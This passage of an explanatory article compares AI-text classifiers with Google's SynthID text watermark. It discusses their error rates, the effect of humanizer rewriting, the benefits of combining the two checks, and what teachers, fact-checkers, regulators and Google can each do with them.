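| 2023–2025 abstracts reworded by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts by Gemini, from 2023–2025 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All Gemini versions from 2023–2025 after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Some of the recent originals may have been flagged correctly, since their authors could have used AI. Still, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Long words and academic vocabulary tended to go with higher scores, so style may explain part of this gap. An earlier test, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), found that humanizing text from the model DeepSeek had a smaller but still large effect. Accuracy fell from 94% to 52% for GPTZero and from 99.7%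 to 71% for Copyleaks, another classifier.

A watermark check would not solve the problem of humanizers, because rewriting a text also destroys most of its mark. It also could not distinguish a student who had Gemini polish an essay from one who had it write the whole thing. If Google was already marking API text when Karr and colleagues ran their experiment, the reworded abstracts may have had a SynthID mark, as the new ones did.

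The check would add evidence that does not depend on style. With a well-chosen key, a theologian's abstract is no more likely to be flagged by mistake than a chemist's. A watermark is therefore useful for confirming a classifier's result, since the two tests are unlikely to be wrong about the same texts. A second classifier would add less, because the same formal style might mislead both. In 2024, Google DeepMind suggested combining SynthID with other methods.

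The 10,000 essays from the earlier example, 500 written by Gemini and the rest by students, show how much this could help. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of the student essays, where the 0.5% is a cautious assumption. As before, the watermark detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the student essays.

| Test | Gemini essays flagged | Human essays flagged |
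|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 450 | 95 |
| Classifier only | 485 | about 48 |
| Flagged by both | about 437 | fewer than 1 |

With these numbers, the classifier alone does better than the watermark alone. Requiring both to flag an essay nearly eliminates false accusations but misses 63 Gemini essays. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, and the benefit shrinks if students use several companies' models.

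A watermark could also identify a text's source more reliably than its style does. Desai and colleagues found that the best models could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other companies, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook text from the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. Another company's model can come to write like Gemini much more easily than it can reproduce a signal that depends on a secret key.

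Readers therefore lose less by being unable to check the watermark than they would have in 2024. If a long English text was written entirely by AI and never edited, they can already learn most of what they want to know from a good classifier. They mainly lose independent confirmation when the result is disputed, and strong evidence that the text came from Gemini.

### Four users today

A teacher who suspects that a student used Gemini for an 800-word essay can run a classifier. A clear "AI" result from a good classifier is strong evidence that AI did much of the wording, but it does not show who came up with the ideas. Karr and colleagues advise against using such a score as the only evidence of misconduct, and suggest looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the student to explain the work. A watermark check would help most if the student denied using AI at all. But Thickstun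 points out that a watermark result is also a probability, so the teacher would still have to weigh error rates.

A fact-checker might receive an anonymous statement about a protest, with a photo. Google's tools can check the photo for a SynthID mark, but the fact-checker can check the statement only with classifiers and ordinary reporting. A positive watermark result would be easier to defend in print than a judgement about style, but it would not show that the statement is false, since a real witness may have asked Gemini to write it up or translate it. Under the EU's code, fact-checkers should have access to text detectors, but Google has not published a way to apply for it.

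A regulator has to find out whether Google really marks its text, and a classifier can't show that, because text can sound exactly like Gemini and have no mark. In its forum replies, Google did not name a tool for authorities, so a regulator would have to use its legal powers to get access to the detector, or give Google a blind test. It could send 1,000 texts in random order, some from Gemini, some by people, and some from a similar Google model running without a watermark. If the detector flagged most of the Gemini texts and hardly any of the others, that would be good evidence that the mark exists and works. Without the unmarked texts from the similar model, Google could do well by recognising Gemini's style.

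Google is best placed to use the mark. It can test any text, measure its detector's error rates on real Gemini output, and use the mark for its own purposes without telling anyone. But secrecy also makes it harder for Google to rebut false claims. If a newspaper wrongly reported that Gemini had written a long threatening letter, Google could test the letter and announce that it had found no mark, and readers would have to take its word for it.
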